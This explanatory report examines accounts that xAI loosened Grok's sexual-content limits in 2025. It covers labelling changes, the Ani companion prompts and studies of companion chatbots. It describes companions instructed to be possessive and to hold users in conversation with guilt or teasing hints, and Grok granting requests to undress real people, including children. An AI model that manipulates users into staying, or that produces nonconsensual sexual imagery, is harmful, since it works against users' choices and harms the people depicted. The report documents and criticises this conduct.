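# Musk's decision to loosen Grok's limits on sexual content to attract users

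## What are Grok, xAI and X, and what did the Washington Post report?

Grok is an AI chatbot, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, that can also create and edit images and video. Musk founded xAI in 2023 and first promoted Grok as a blunter, less "woke" rival to ChatGPT. People use it through its own app and website, in Tesla cars, and on X, the social network formerly called Twitter. By January 2026 Grok was notorious because X users had, around the turn of the year, used it to make sexualised pictures from ordinary photographs of real women and children.

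*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin published on 2 February 2026, traced that episode to choices inside the company. It reported that xAI had loosened its limits on sexual content during 2025, while Musk pressed for more users, and had ignored warnings from staff. The loosening is easier to establish than whether Musk himself chose it, and whether he did so to increase engagement (how often and how long people use a product).

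### Three companies under one owner

Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with a group of AI researchers, when OpenAI and Google were already years ahead. He said its AI would be "maximally truth-seeking" and accused competitors of bending the truth to suit their politics. The first version of Grok, released that November to paying users of X, was designed to be edgy, jokey and occasionally vulgar. xAI added image generation to Grok in August 2024. In March 2025 it added an editor that let users upload a photo and describe the changes they wanted.

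xAI acquired X the same month, March 2025, in an all-stock deal worth $33 billion; Musk had bought the network, then called Twitter, in 2022 and renamed it, according to Fortune (2026). SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which Musk's rocket company filed with US regulators before selling shares to the public, gives 28 March as the date the deal took effect and describes X as a "foundational distribution and data engine" for the group's AI. From that date, one company trained the chatbot, ran the network on which it published, and employed the people who moderated that network.

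SpaceX then bought xAI, effective 2 February 2026. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), and Musk signed the announcement. SpaceX's accounts treat both purchases as transactions between entities under common control, meaning that Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller. He therefore had the power to set Grok's limits, but it is uncertain whether and how he used it.

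xAI became SpaceXAI in July 2026. It became SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, in October, after President Trump told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of AI. Nearly all the events at issue happened while the company was still called xAI.

### What keeps a chatbot from producing something

A chatbot's limits on sexual content, or guardrails, are set in several places, and different people can change them at different speeds.

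The deepest limits come from training. A model first learns to produce text or pictures from a very large collection of examples. The company then tunes it. Workers label and rate its outputs, and engineers adjust the model to produce more of what the raters approved. If the raters reward refusals of a certain kind of request, the model learns to refuse such requests. At xAI the raters are hundreds of "AI tutors" in a group known as the human data team, so what the tutors are allowed to label affects what Grok learns to make. These limits take time to change, and a model trained well to refuse will usually, but not always, do so.

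The system prompt is much easier to alter. It is a set of written instructions that the chatbot receives before the user's message, and an employee with access can rewrite it in minutes. In February 2025, Grok briefly refused to use sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had edited the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025). Babuschkin had an obvious reason to distance Musk from an edit that protected him. But if his account is right, one person could change what Grok told the public without anyone's approval, so a change in Grok's behaviour is, on its own, weak evidence of an order from xAI's leadership.

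Filters are programs separate from the model that can check a user's request before the model acts on it, or the result before the user gets it. Social networks also screen what people post. To detect child abuse imagery, X typically compared pictures with a database of known illegal ones, so a newly generated picture would not automatically set off the check.

Other rules govern who may use a tool, in which country and in what setting. xAI can restrict a feature to paying accounts, or switch it off where the output is illegal. It can also deliberately offer a looser setting, such as Spicy mode in Grok's image and video tool Imagine, which permits sexualised output. SpaceX's filing lists Spicy mode among features "designed to generate more candid, direct, or less reserved or irreverent outputs", according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*. Common Sense Media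 (2026), an American non-profit that assesses technology for families, found that Grok's own account on X had weaker content rules than the Grok app, even though the account replies in public, where millions can see the result.

The accusation that "xAI removed the guardrails" could therefore refer to new instructions for tutors, an edited prompt, a missing filter or a product launch. The evidence of who decided is different for each.

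Nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) means real or fabricated sexual or nude images of a real person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told PBS that other people can post a picture of you or your child even if you have no account on X or Grok. In the United States, the Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in April 2025, covers the publication of computer-generated intimate images as well as real ones, as The Daily Beast noted. Laws differ on how much an image must reveal before it counts, which matters here because many of the images Grok produced on X showed women in bikinis or underwear rather than nude. "Undressing" means using AI to edit a photo of a real person so that they appear in revealing clothes or naked.

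Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of children, regardless of consent. In many countries the legal definition includes AI-generated imagery. In January 2026, researchers published counts of "sexualised images", some of which appeared to depict children. This category is broader than NCII or CSAM as a court would apply the terms, so the figures are not counts of crimes.

### The Post's account and the order of events

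According to Siddiqui and colleagues, xAI began preparing its staff for explicit material in the spring of 2025, when it asked its human data team to sign a waiver agreeing to work with it. After Musk returned from his job in the Trump administration, he was constantly at the office and championed a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spent conversing with Grok. Over the following months, xAI released companions (Grok characters with fixed personalities) such as the flirtatious Ani, relaxed its rules about training on sexual material, and loosened limits on what Grok would produce. Safety staff at X warned management about illegal images, while xAI's own AI safety team had two or three members. In December, xAI built its image editor into X. Large numbers of sexualised pictures of real people followed, and Grok, which had long trailed its competitors in the app stores, entered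 the top ten in Apple's.

The Post published its report on Monday 2 February 2026, the day SpaceX acquired xAI. The syndicated copy in The Nightly, an Australian news site, has no exact date but places January's events "last month". *Inside Grok's pivot to porn* (Dodds), a follow-up in the British newspaper the Independent, dates the story to "Monday". *xAI attracted users with a sexual content strategy in its Grok chatbot* (Hüseynzadə, 2026) summarised it for an Azerbaijani technology site on Tuesday 3 February, so that Monday was 2 February.

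The main events run as follows. Those of 2025 come from the Post, apart from the purchase of X.

- 28 March 2025: xAI acquired X.
- Spring 2025: xAI gave the human data team the waiver, some weeks before Musk formally left government in May.
- June 2025: a post on X about Grok editing photos of real women drew more than 27 million views.
- July 2025: xAI released Ani.
- Summer 2025: by this point, two people told the Post, xAI had dropped its earlier advice to skip sexual material when reviewing Grok's outputs.
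- December 2025: three senior staff responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced their departures early in the month. In the same month xAI merged its image-editing tools into X.
- 29 December 2025 to 8 January 2026: Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images, by an estimate from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis, put the number showing women at 1.8 million or more.
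- 6 January 2026: Britain's technology minister demanded action from X, one of several governments to protest, as reported by Chan (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*.
- 9 January 2026: Grok's account on X stopped making images for users who do not pay.
- 14 January 2026: X announced a block on edits that put real people in revealing clothing, in places where such images are illegal. California's attorney general opened an investigation the same day.
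- 2 February 2026: SpaceX acquired xAI, and the Post published its report.
- 3 February 2026: French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices, according to PBS News.

The waiver went out before Musk had officially left Washington, so his pressure in meetings after May cannot explain it. The early date does not clear him, though, because he owned xAI throughout and could have given instructions from anywhere. The Post is also a little inconsistent about when he came back. One passage describes him as a visible presence at xAI in "the early spring", and another says he has been a constant presence since May. It says Ani was released "weeks after" his arrival, which fits a return in May or June much better than one in early spring.

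### Who stands behind each claim

The Post drew on interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, on "multiple people familiar with Musk's thinking", and on documents. Some of these people asked for anonymity because they feared professional retaliation, and the article names no former employee of either company. The Post is fairly careful, though, to say how many people support a given statement.

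| Claim in the Post's report | Basis |
|---|---|
| xAI asked the human data team to agree to work with explicit material | A copy of the waiver, and two former employees who confirmed receiving it |
| xAI instructed its companions to hold users' attention by emotional and sexual means | Source code from Grok's website, which the Post obtained and verified |
| xAI told the team to ask job candidates whether they would work with explicit material | A human resources note; the Post does not say how it learned of the note |
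| xAI at first advised several teams to skip sexual material, so as not to teach Grok to make it | Three people |
| That advice had changed by summer 2025 | Two people |
| Musk was constantly at the office and pressed to make Grok more popular | Two people |
| Musk championed "user active seconds" in meeting after meeting | Two people |
| X's safety teams repeatedly warned management about illegal sexual images | Two people |
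| xAI's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025 | Two people |
| X's safety teams had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact | Two people |
| Staff had to listen to a stream of users' sexual conversations with Grok | One person, a manager |
| xAI permitted the labelling of AI-made nude images, and Grok met about 90 per cent of the undressing requests that this worker saw | One person, who worked on the image generator |
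| The audio team regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations | One person, who worked on audio |
| X's filters were not equipped for AI-made nudity | One person |
| Musk messaged xAI engineers to make Grok more "based" | Ashley St. Clair, by name |

The numbers in the right-hand column cannot be added to get a total number of sources, because the Post does not say whether "two of the people" are the same pair each time. It is even harder to tell which statements came from the people familiar with Musk's thinking. The Post mentions them once, in its general sentence about sourcing, and does not describe the source of any particular statement that way. The same general sentence contains the broadest charges, that xAI rolled back guardrails on sexual material and ignored internal warnings. Those charges rest on the interviews and documents as a whole, and so on the reporters' judgement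 of what they showed.

The Post's strongest evidence is the waiver and the source code. From these one can be confident that xAI expected its staff to handle sexual content and wrote companions meant to keep people talking. Neither document, as quoted, identifies who made the decision. The evidence for Musk's personal role comes from former staff, who describe his pressure for popularity and his favourite metric, and from St. Clair, a writer and the mother of one of his children. She told the Post that Musk was "intimately involved" with Grok's programming and outputs and would often show her his messages to engineers. She may well have seen such messages, but she was also fighting Musk for custody of their son and had sued xAI in January over sexualised images of her. The word "based", internet slang for being unapologetically oneself, usually with a political edge, is not an instruction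 about sex.

The published account describes pressure to gain users, followed by looser rules and sexual products, and cites witnesses to parts of this sequence. It quotes no written order from Musk to remove safeguards and cites no one who heard him give a spoken one. The account is therefore fairly good evidence of the direction the company took, but much weaker evidence that Musk himself made the decision.

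Musk and xAI did not respond to a detailed request for comment from the Post, and X did not respond to a separate one. The article instead cites Musk's public remarks from January. He said that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, that any failures came from "adversarial hacking" of its prompts, and that xAI fixes them at once. He was talking about the images and did not address the waiver, the metric or the staff warnings.

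Some later coverage went further than the Post's report. Dodds wrote that Musk "reportedly told engineers to lean into sexual features", but the Post's article contains no such statement. Knobloch, in *Media report*, an article for the German technology site heise, suggested that the deepfakes themselves "may have been intentionally generated" to make X more interesting. The Post had reported that xAI embraced sexual material as part of a push for users, not that it intended strangers to be undressed in deepfakes. Neither article cited new witnesses or documents on these points, so neither adds evidence that Musk gave an order.

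## How did xAI change Grok's training on sexual material?

How much xAI's waiver matters depends on how the tutors' judgements get into Grok.

### How labelling changes a model

After its first round of training, on an enormous number of captioned pictures, an image generator might draw roughly recognizable bicycles whose chains often lead nowhere. The company shows a tutor four of its drawings and asks which is best, and the tutor picks the one in which the chain joins the pedals to the back wheel. Tutors make thousands of such choices, which the company collects as training data. Often it first trains a second model to predict which drawing a tutor would prefer, because that model can score far more drawings than people could look at. Engineers then adjust the generator's internal numbers, a little at a time, so that drawings with high scores become more likely. The generator then draws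 chains correctly more often, without anyone having written a rule about them.

Tutors also describe images and transcribe recordings. If a tutor labels a picture "red bicycle with drop handlebars, seen from the left", the model can learn which shapes go with which words, and later produce drop handlebars on request. A voice model can similarly learn from transcripts to connect sounds to words.

If the company tells its tutors to skip every bicycle, the generator can still draw one from what it learned in the first round, but it keeps getting the chain wrong while its other drawings improve. It does not learn to refuse, because no tutor has rewarded it for declining. A skip rule therefore leaves a model less skilled at something without training it to refuse, and the effect of dropping the rule depends on which answers the tutors then reward.

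xAI was already using instructions to tutors to give Grok a distinctive character. Five workers described a training document that new tutors had to review, which set out the company's "principles" and how to spot bias, according to Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke*. Otto Kässi, a former Oxford researcher who has studied data annotation, told the publication that the approach was a way to make Grok different from every other chatbot. The subject there was politics, but it makes it hard to believe that xAI thought of its labelling rules as mere housekeeping.

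### From skipping to labelling

In the waiver of spring 2025, xAI told its human data team to expect "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content", which might be "traumatising" or cause them psychological stress, according to Siddiqui and colleagues. Some of the team found this alarming at a company whose website gave its purpose as accelerating scientific discovery. Some employees recalled thinking that xAI might now be willing to produce whatever would attract and keep users. They were guessing at the company's motive, and they spoke to reporters after later events had seemed to support the guess.

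Soon after Musk returned to xAI's offices, human resources sent the team a note telling them to ask job candidates whether they would be comfortable working with explicit material. xAI probably saw this as a continuing part of the job, since a company would be unlikely to screen recruits for a task it expected to finish in a few weeks.

The change most likely to affect Grok itself was in the labelling rules. Sources told Siddiqui and colleagues that by summer 2025 xAI had dropped its earlier advice to skip sexual and other sensitive material. xAI told one person who worked with Grok's image generator that it was fine to label AI-made nude images of people. The reporters don't give an exact date for the change or say who ordered it.

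The same worker had seen requests to undress people since the spring, and thought Grok granted most of them. Some of this may have happened while the skip rule still applied. If so, the rule did little to stop Grok from making such pictures, which is not very surprising, since skipping material gives a model no practice in refusing.

Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI faced internal controversy over ‘Project Rabbit’* (2025), an Indian trade site's summary of reporting by Business Insider, describes a project initially meant to improve Grok's voice conversations. Users' requests soon made it largely sexual. Staff transcribed explicit conversations, and xAI allegedly also asked them to read semi-pornographic scripts to train characters including Ani. "It was basically audio porn," one former employee said. xAI paused the project in spring 2025, resumed it after introducing "sexy" and "unhinged"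 chat modes, and ended it in August.

xAI paused the explicit audio project in the spring, so at least some of that work had begun by then, whereas the labelling advice is only known to have changed by the summer. Perhaps xAI exempted the voice project from the advice to skip sexual material, or the advice reached only certain teams. Either way, xAI did not go from avoiding sexual material to embracing it in a single day. The pause also suggests that somebody at the company had doubts or other priorities, though Storyboard18 gives no reason for it.

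The Post's sources may well be describing the same work. An employee who worked on Grok's audio recognition said the team regularly trained it on sexually explicit conversations, and sometimes on depictions of sexual violence. A manager said that in the months after the waiver, staff suddenly had to listen to a stream of sexual audio, including users' exchanges with Grok's chatbots and lewd conversations between people in Tesla cars and the car's chatbot. Siddiqui and colleagues add that the material came up as the team worked to train Grok "to engage in such interactions". If this is right, the recordings were meant to make Grok better at sexual conversation.

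### What the tutors saw and heard

Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content* (2025), the most extensive independent reporting on this work, appeared on 21 September 2025, more than four months before the Post's. Its reporters interviewed more than 30 current and former xAI workers, 12 of whom had dealt with sexually explicit material, including requests for CSAM, according to Republic World's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Faces New Controversy*. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot linked to sexually explicit* (2025) reports that some of the workers said Grok had actually produced such material.

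The proportion of all tutors who saw explicit content could be a good deal higher or lower than 12 in 30, because reporters find interviewees through contacts and through people with something to tell. The two investigations also may not be fully independent, since the Post's unnamed former employees may include people who had already talked to Business Insider. Still, a dozen people describing similar work is much better evidence than the one or two behind most of the Post's individual statements. Some of the dozen still worked at xAI, so resentment at having lost a job cannot explain all of their accounts.

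The workers described the job as unpleasant, much as the waiver had predicted. One, who had quit over the amount of upsetting material, told Business Insider that "you have to have thick skin to work here", Tangermann reports in *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users*. Another said that the job had made them sick. Several felt that they were "eavesdropping", because users clearly did not realise that anybody was listening. This harms users as well as staff, since people who talk sexually to a car presumably have not considered that a tutor might transcribe it.

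According to Tangermann, xAI laid off 500 workers in September 2025, including people in charge of data annotation, and appointed a college student who had left high school in 2023 to head the department that trains Grok. In November a news report described tutors having to give up rights to their faces and voices. OECD's *xAI Compels Employees to Surrender Biometric Data for Flirtatious AI Chatbot* (2025), an entry in the intergovernmental organisation's database of AI incidents, connects this requirement with Ani. The entry's explanation is labelled "AI generated", so its details may be unreliable.

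xAI did give its tutors a procedure for illegal material. They had to flag CSAM in an internal system, so that the company could quarantine it and keep it out of future training data. More recently they also had to report each case directly to a manager, as workers told Business Insider, according to Storyboard18. This is a sensible rule, and it counts against any suggestion that xAI wanted Grok to learn from such material. It also means that, if tutors followed it, managers were hearing about individual cases by September 2025, three months before the image editor reached everyone on X.

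Whether the quarantine worked is in dispute. A proposed class action in a California federal court alleges that xAI knowingly lets Grok create nonconsensual sexual images, including CSAM, and then "recycles" them to train it, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. The plaintiff has a stake in the outcome. The allegation contradicts the rule that the workers described, although a company can have such a rule and still miss some of the material it covers.

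OpenAI and Anthropic had reported AI-generated CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. The centre told Business Insider that xAI filed no reports for 2024, a year in which the centre received 67,000 reports involving generative AI. Grok had image generation for less than five months of that year, so xAI may have had less to report than bigger rivals. Still, the absence of any reports is strange for a chatbot open to millions of people, and it suggests that xAI was either not looking very hard or not passing on what it found.

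### Was xAI labelling sexual material in order to block it?

Much of this has a more innocent explanation. A company that wants to keep pornography out of its product needs people to look at it, because filters learn to recognise nudity from pictures that people have labelled, and somebody has to rate a chatbot's refusals. Content moderators at other companies sign similar waivers, and an employer that didn't warn them would deserve more criticism than one that did.

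The waiver fits this explanation well. It covers violent and otherwise disturbing content as well as sexual content, and it is mostly a warning about exposure. Storyboard18 reports that many workers told Business Insider their agreements covered general annotation as well as adult projects, since explicit requests could turn up anywhere. Any company that lets the public type freely into a chatbot has that problem. The interview question for recruits would also make sense for a team of moderators, and the quarantine rule is what one would hope to find. Taken alone, even the permission to label AI-made nudes could have been meant to improve a filter.

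xAI's reason for dropping the advice to skip sexual material is less clear. If xAI first gave that advice to avoid teaching Grok to make such content, as the Post's sources reported, then it understood the risk and later accepted it. It could have dropped the advice safely by telling tutors to reward refusals, but none of the former employees in the account by Siddiqui and colleagues describes such an instruction. The image worker's impression of how often Grok complied also suggests they were not told to, though it is one person's estimate and partly predates the summer.

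The audio work is the hardest part to explain as training for a filter. A filter for explicit speech could learn from recordings of users, which xAI already had. Recordings of staff reading semi-pornographic scripts are far more useful for teaching a voice to perform them. xAI also restarted Project Rabbit after introducing a "sexy" mode, and the "adult projects" in the workers' agreements would be odd if the company's only aim were to keep adult content out. By July, when it released Ani, xAI was offering the public the sort of conversation that a filter would be meant to prevent.

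xAI's own defence has been about users. In November 2026, when Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies, Virginia's attorney general alleged that they had "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to push Grok to new users. The company answered that it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the image and video tool, according to Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*. That may be a fair account of some of the abuse. It does not explain why the labelling rules changed before most of the abuse took place.

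Another possibility is that xAI was neither blocking sexual content nor promoting it, but trying to stop Grok from refusing acceptable requests. Models trained to refuse too broadly will turn down medical questions or a request for a love scene in a novel, and developers correct this by labelling sexual material and rewarding acceptable answers. Musk had "been unhappy about over-censoring" on Grok for a long time, according to an unnamed source with knowledge of xAI in a CNN report carried by KEYT, a Californian television station. This could explain the new labelling advice. It could also explain some of the explicit conversation, if xAI considered sexual talk between an adult and a chatbot acceptable. In that case, xAI made the change deliberately, but without necessarily intending Grok to undress strangers.

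It is hard to train a model to follow that intention, however. A model that has learned to draw invented naked adults has most of the skill it needs to draw a real one, and if tutors have rewarded it for complying with explicit requests, it is less likely to refuse the next one. When xAI ended the advice to skip sexual material, it took on the job of teaching the model, or a filter around it, to distinguish fictional consenting adults from real people in photographs, and adults from children. Fallon McNulty, who runs the exploited-children centre's work in this area, told Business Insider that this is much more delicate than applying a hard rule against nudity, and that companies which permit nudity "have to take really strong measures" to keep children out of the results, as quoted by Tangermann.

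## How were Grok's companion characters written to keep users talking?

In July 2025 xAI began using animated companions such as Ani to sell the kind of sexual conversation it had been training Grok to have. The companions' system prompts are good evidence of how xAI meant to hold users' attention, because a person chose to write them, whereas a model can pick up habits in training that no one chose.

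### What user active seconds counts

User active seconds, the measure of conversation time that Musk reportedly championed, was probably new only to xAI, though Siddiqui and colleagues describe it as new. Robison (2024) reported in *Elon Musk’s new ‘user seconds’ metric is another curious chapter* that Musk announced in January 2024 that X had reached a seven-day average of 360.7 billion "user seconds", and that he called this kind of figure the "hardest to game". Someone at X told Robison that counts of daily or monthly users include any bot that stays logged in.

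Musk had publicly praised the measure at X, which makes it more plausible that he pushed it at xAI. He also seems unlikely to have devised it with flirtatious chatbots in mind.

Totals like this are hard to interpret. The trade site Social Media Today divided a similar figure for X, 364 billion seconds a day, by the network's 250 million daily users. The result was about 24 minutes each, less than the 30 minutes X had previously claimed. Robison pointed out that the average time per person rises when casual users leave and devoted ones stay.

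It is also unclear whether the extra time with a chatbot does the user any good. Suppose 1,000 people ask each of two chatbots how to get red wine out of a shirt. (The numbers are invented.) Bot A gives a good answer, and everyone leaves after two minutes. Bot B gives the same answer and then asks how the wine got there. Of its users, 400 leave anyway, but the other 600 chat for eight more minutes, some only to be polite.

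| Invented example | Bot A | Bot B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Users satisfied with the exchange | 900 | 700 |
| User active seconds | 1,000 × 120 = 120,000 | (400 × 120) + (600 × 600) = 408,000 |

Bot B has fewer satisfied users than Bot A but scores more than three times as high. Even if half of its users get so tired of it that they never return, and the rest behave as before, it will score 204,000 the next day, still well ahead of Bot A.

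Musk's liking for total chat time as a measure does not show that he wanted anyone manipulated. People use a companion for conversation, so a long chat may well mean that the user is enjoying it, and the total also rises when new people join. But a team under pressure to raise the total can do so by making it harder for existing users to leave, and it could not tell from the total alone that it was annoying them.

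### The launch of Ani, Rudi and Valentine

Musk announced the companions on 14 July 2025 as a feature for subscribers to SuperGrok, which cost $30 a month, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Turns His AI Into a Flirty Anime Girlfriend*. He called it a "soft launch" and spent the day encouraging people to try it. The first two characters were Ani, a young blonde woman drawn in anime style, and Bad Rudi, a foul-mouthed red panda. xAI soon added Valentine, a shaggy-haired man with a vaguely British accent.

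Conger explained in *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*, a 2025 New York Times report, that larger competitors such as OpenAI and Meta had avoided making chatbots for sexual conversation. Smaller companies that allowed intimate content usually left users to design their own characters, whereas xAI wrote the explicit characters itself.

Musk publicly promoted Grok's companions. Conger reports that he shared a clip of Ani dancing in underwear. *‘Oh, Ani!’* (Olson, 2025) reports that two days after the launch he was promoting the character on X while pointing to Grok's rise in the app store rankings. He evidently knew what the product was and was happy to mention it alongside Grok's growth. His promotion is better evidence of his attitude than anything unnamed staff have said about the companions, though it doesn't show that he ordered the feature.

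The app that contained Ani was rated 12+ on the App Store, according to International Business Times UK. Users had to enter a birth year that made them over 18 to reach the explicit companions. xAI also offered a mode for children, but TIME's *Elon Musk's AI Grok Offers Sexualized Anime Bot* reported that testers could still talk to Ani in that mode, although it replaced Bad Rudi with a milder panda. The App Store rating has since risen to 16+, according to Protect Young Eyes' *Grok App Review*.

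### Jealousy, sexual escalation and stalled chats

Some of the companions' instructions that the Post obtained had been public for months. MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* quoted parts of Ani's instructions the week the companions launched, and 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* later found that anyone could read the prompts for a range of characters on Grok's website. There is little doubt that the material is genuine, since three outlets have described such instructions.

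xAI instructed Ani to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and "possessive of the user", and to shout expletives when jealous. With a companion like this, a user may come to feel that leaving, or mentioning somebody else, will cause a scene. Carlos, a user who had been chatting with Ani four or five times a day, told Conger that he had informed the chatbot he was married and wanted no more intimate conversations. It swore at him and expressed jealousy. When testers for Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) tried the companions, the characters compared themselves with users' real friends and claimed to be more understanding and more available.

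xAI may not have written the jealousy in order to keep people talking, however. The possessive girlfriend is a stock figure in anime, and some users presumably enjoy the drama. Siddiqui and colleagues report that xAI deliberately told Ani to hook users, but the lines they quote from Ani's own instructions describe a personality and do not mention keeping anyone in the chat. In Carlos's case the jealousy seems to have backfired, since he cut back his use and deleted his chat history.

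The sexual instructions are easier to link to the time users spent talking. MediaPost reports that xAI told Ani to "be explicit and initiate", so the character was supposed to bring up sex unprompted. Another line encouraged it to "go full Literotica", a reference to a website of erotic stories. xAI then built a game around the sexual content. According to online guides that Conger consulted, users earned points for long conversations, for sharing their hopes and dreams and for remembering earlier conversations. At level three, Ani appeared in lingerie. Common Sense Media found that "streaks" of unbroken use unlocked new clothing, and that the app sent notifications inviting users back to sexual scenes.

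Subscribers who had paid $30 still had to talk to the companions before xAI showed them the lingerie. A company that only wanted to sell erotica to adults could have shown it to anyone who had paid. This requirement is the best evidence in the companions' design that xAI was using sexual content to increase engagement, and it does not depend on any former employee's guess about motives.

xAI's plainest instructions were for conversations that flagged. It told one companion to "toss in a fun question or a random story" if the chat stalled, and another to leave the user "wanting more right now". The prompt for a conspiracy theorist persona, which 404 Media quotes, included an instruction to keep the human engaged with follow-up questions "when appropriate". This is the least troubling of the techniques, since a good dinner host does much the same, but here xAI did state the aim of prolonging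 the conversation.

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had had romantic relationships with AI companions, and collected chat logs from most of them. The only Grok user, a 19-year-old man, had told his companion that he was feeling down, and it had cheered him up. The companion then kept the conversation going by asking what sort of better he felt, offering to "sweet-talk" him for a while, and adding that it had "all the time for you". One man's chat log is little evidence of how often this happens, but the exchange is what one would expect from instructions like these.

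None of this was unusual for companion apps. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) followed a script to test the five most popular ones, including Replika and Nomi, and recorded each feature that served the company at the user's expense. They found many such features in every app, and levels and erotica were common across the group. xAI's staff could therefore have copied most of the design from competitors without any instruction from Musk.

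### Do emotional appeals keep people in a chat?

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports the most direct experiment. The researchers first held 200 short conversations on each of six existing apps, ended each one with a farewell, and classified the reply. On five of the apps, 37 per cent of the replies used some kind of emotional manipulation, such as guilt or a hint that the user was about to miss something. The rate ranged from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a mental wellness app, produced no manipulative replies, so companies can evidently build companions that don't use these tactics.

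They then tested whether the tactics worked. They had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The companion answered with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random, and each person could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the user's goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
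| Polite farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Hint that the bot has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Role-played grabbing of the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Complaint that the user has not answered | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Plea that the bot exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

All five differences from the polite farewell are statistically significant, and the first is large, at about one standard deviation in time. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. People who got the hint stayed because they were curious, and some who got the pushier replies wrote back because they were angry. Enjoyment did not explain the extra engagement. A measure like user active seconds would count the time someone spends typing that the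 bot is creepy the same as any other time.

The pushier tactics also made people more likely to say they would quit the app. The researchers showed each of another 1,137 people one of the replies and asked how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 46 after a neutral farewell, 70 after the needy plea and 74 after the grabbed arm. It was only 43 after the hint, the tactic that had kept people longest.

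De Freitas and colleagues did not test Grok. Grok's instruction to revive a stalled chat with a story is fairly close to the hint, which worked well. Ani's possessiveness is closer to the needy and coercive replies, which worked less well and annoyed people. But the experiment covered only what the bot said when users tried to leave, and its participants were paid and new to the bot. Someone who pays $30 a month to talk to a character written as a jealous girlfriend may react differently. The experiment also doesn't show how many seconds, if any, these instructions added to Grok's total.

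*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed 2,028 British adults over a longer period, four weeks. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues altered the internal workings of Llama, an open model, to make it more or less relationship-seeking, and randomly assigned each person to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, out of 100, than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Yet people who had the relationship-seeking versions were sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Their psychological and social health did not improve detectably.

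People in the trial liked the moderately warm versions of the model best, and the most intense ones less. If the same is true of Grok, an instruction in capital letters to be extremely jealous may be too much even for a company that cares only about usage. But this is a guess, because the model in the trial was neither sexual nor a cartoon.

### Loneliness, dependence and minors

The simplest argument for products like Ani is that adults may talk about sex with a chatbot if they want to. Alex Cardinell, the founder of Nomi, told Conger that many of his users are divorced or widowed, and that exploring what they want with a chatbot can be safer than meeting someone, since they can close the app at any time. His point is reasonable, though he sells such a product. Vivian, who talks to Valentine every day, sometimes for hours, told Conger that she had become happier and gone back to writing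 poetry. Musk predicted, without offering evidence, that the companions would increase the birth rate.

In earlier experiments, De Freitas and other colleagues found that talking to an AI companion makes people feel less lonely, chiefly because they feel heard. Kirk and colleagues found no lasting benefit after a month, but the two results are compatible, since a chatbot could make someone feel better for an evening without improving their life in the long run.

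The evidence that companion chatbots create dependence is more mixed than critics tend to assume. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial in which researchers assigned people either to chat with Replika or to play word games over three weeks, and predicted that the chatbot would not be more habit-forming than the games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same trial, with 183 participants, and reports that four weeks after it ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. However, people assigned to use a chatbot probably form weaker habits than people who seek one out.

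The argument that adults can choose for themselves is weakest when a chatbot is designed to work against their choices. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply, and in three quarters of them the person had repeated that they wanted to leave. Agreeing to an erotic conversation doesn't mean agreeing to a bot that makes it awkward to stop, and Cardinell's point about closing the app depends on people finding that easy to do.

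Access by minors is a more serious and better-supported objection. Common Sense Media tested Grok between November 2025 and January 2026 using accounts for 13- to 17-year-olds. Grok's website did not ask for an age, and a teenager who gave the app a false birth date got the same access as an adult. Even Good Rudi, the companion that xAI offered to under-18s, eventually produced sexual content in long conversations. In August 2025, 44 state attorneys general had already urged xAI and 11 other technology companies to protect children from erotic AI content. xAI could have checked ages properly and still let Vivian use Valentine.

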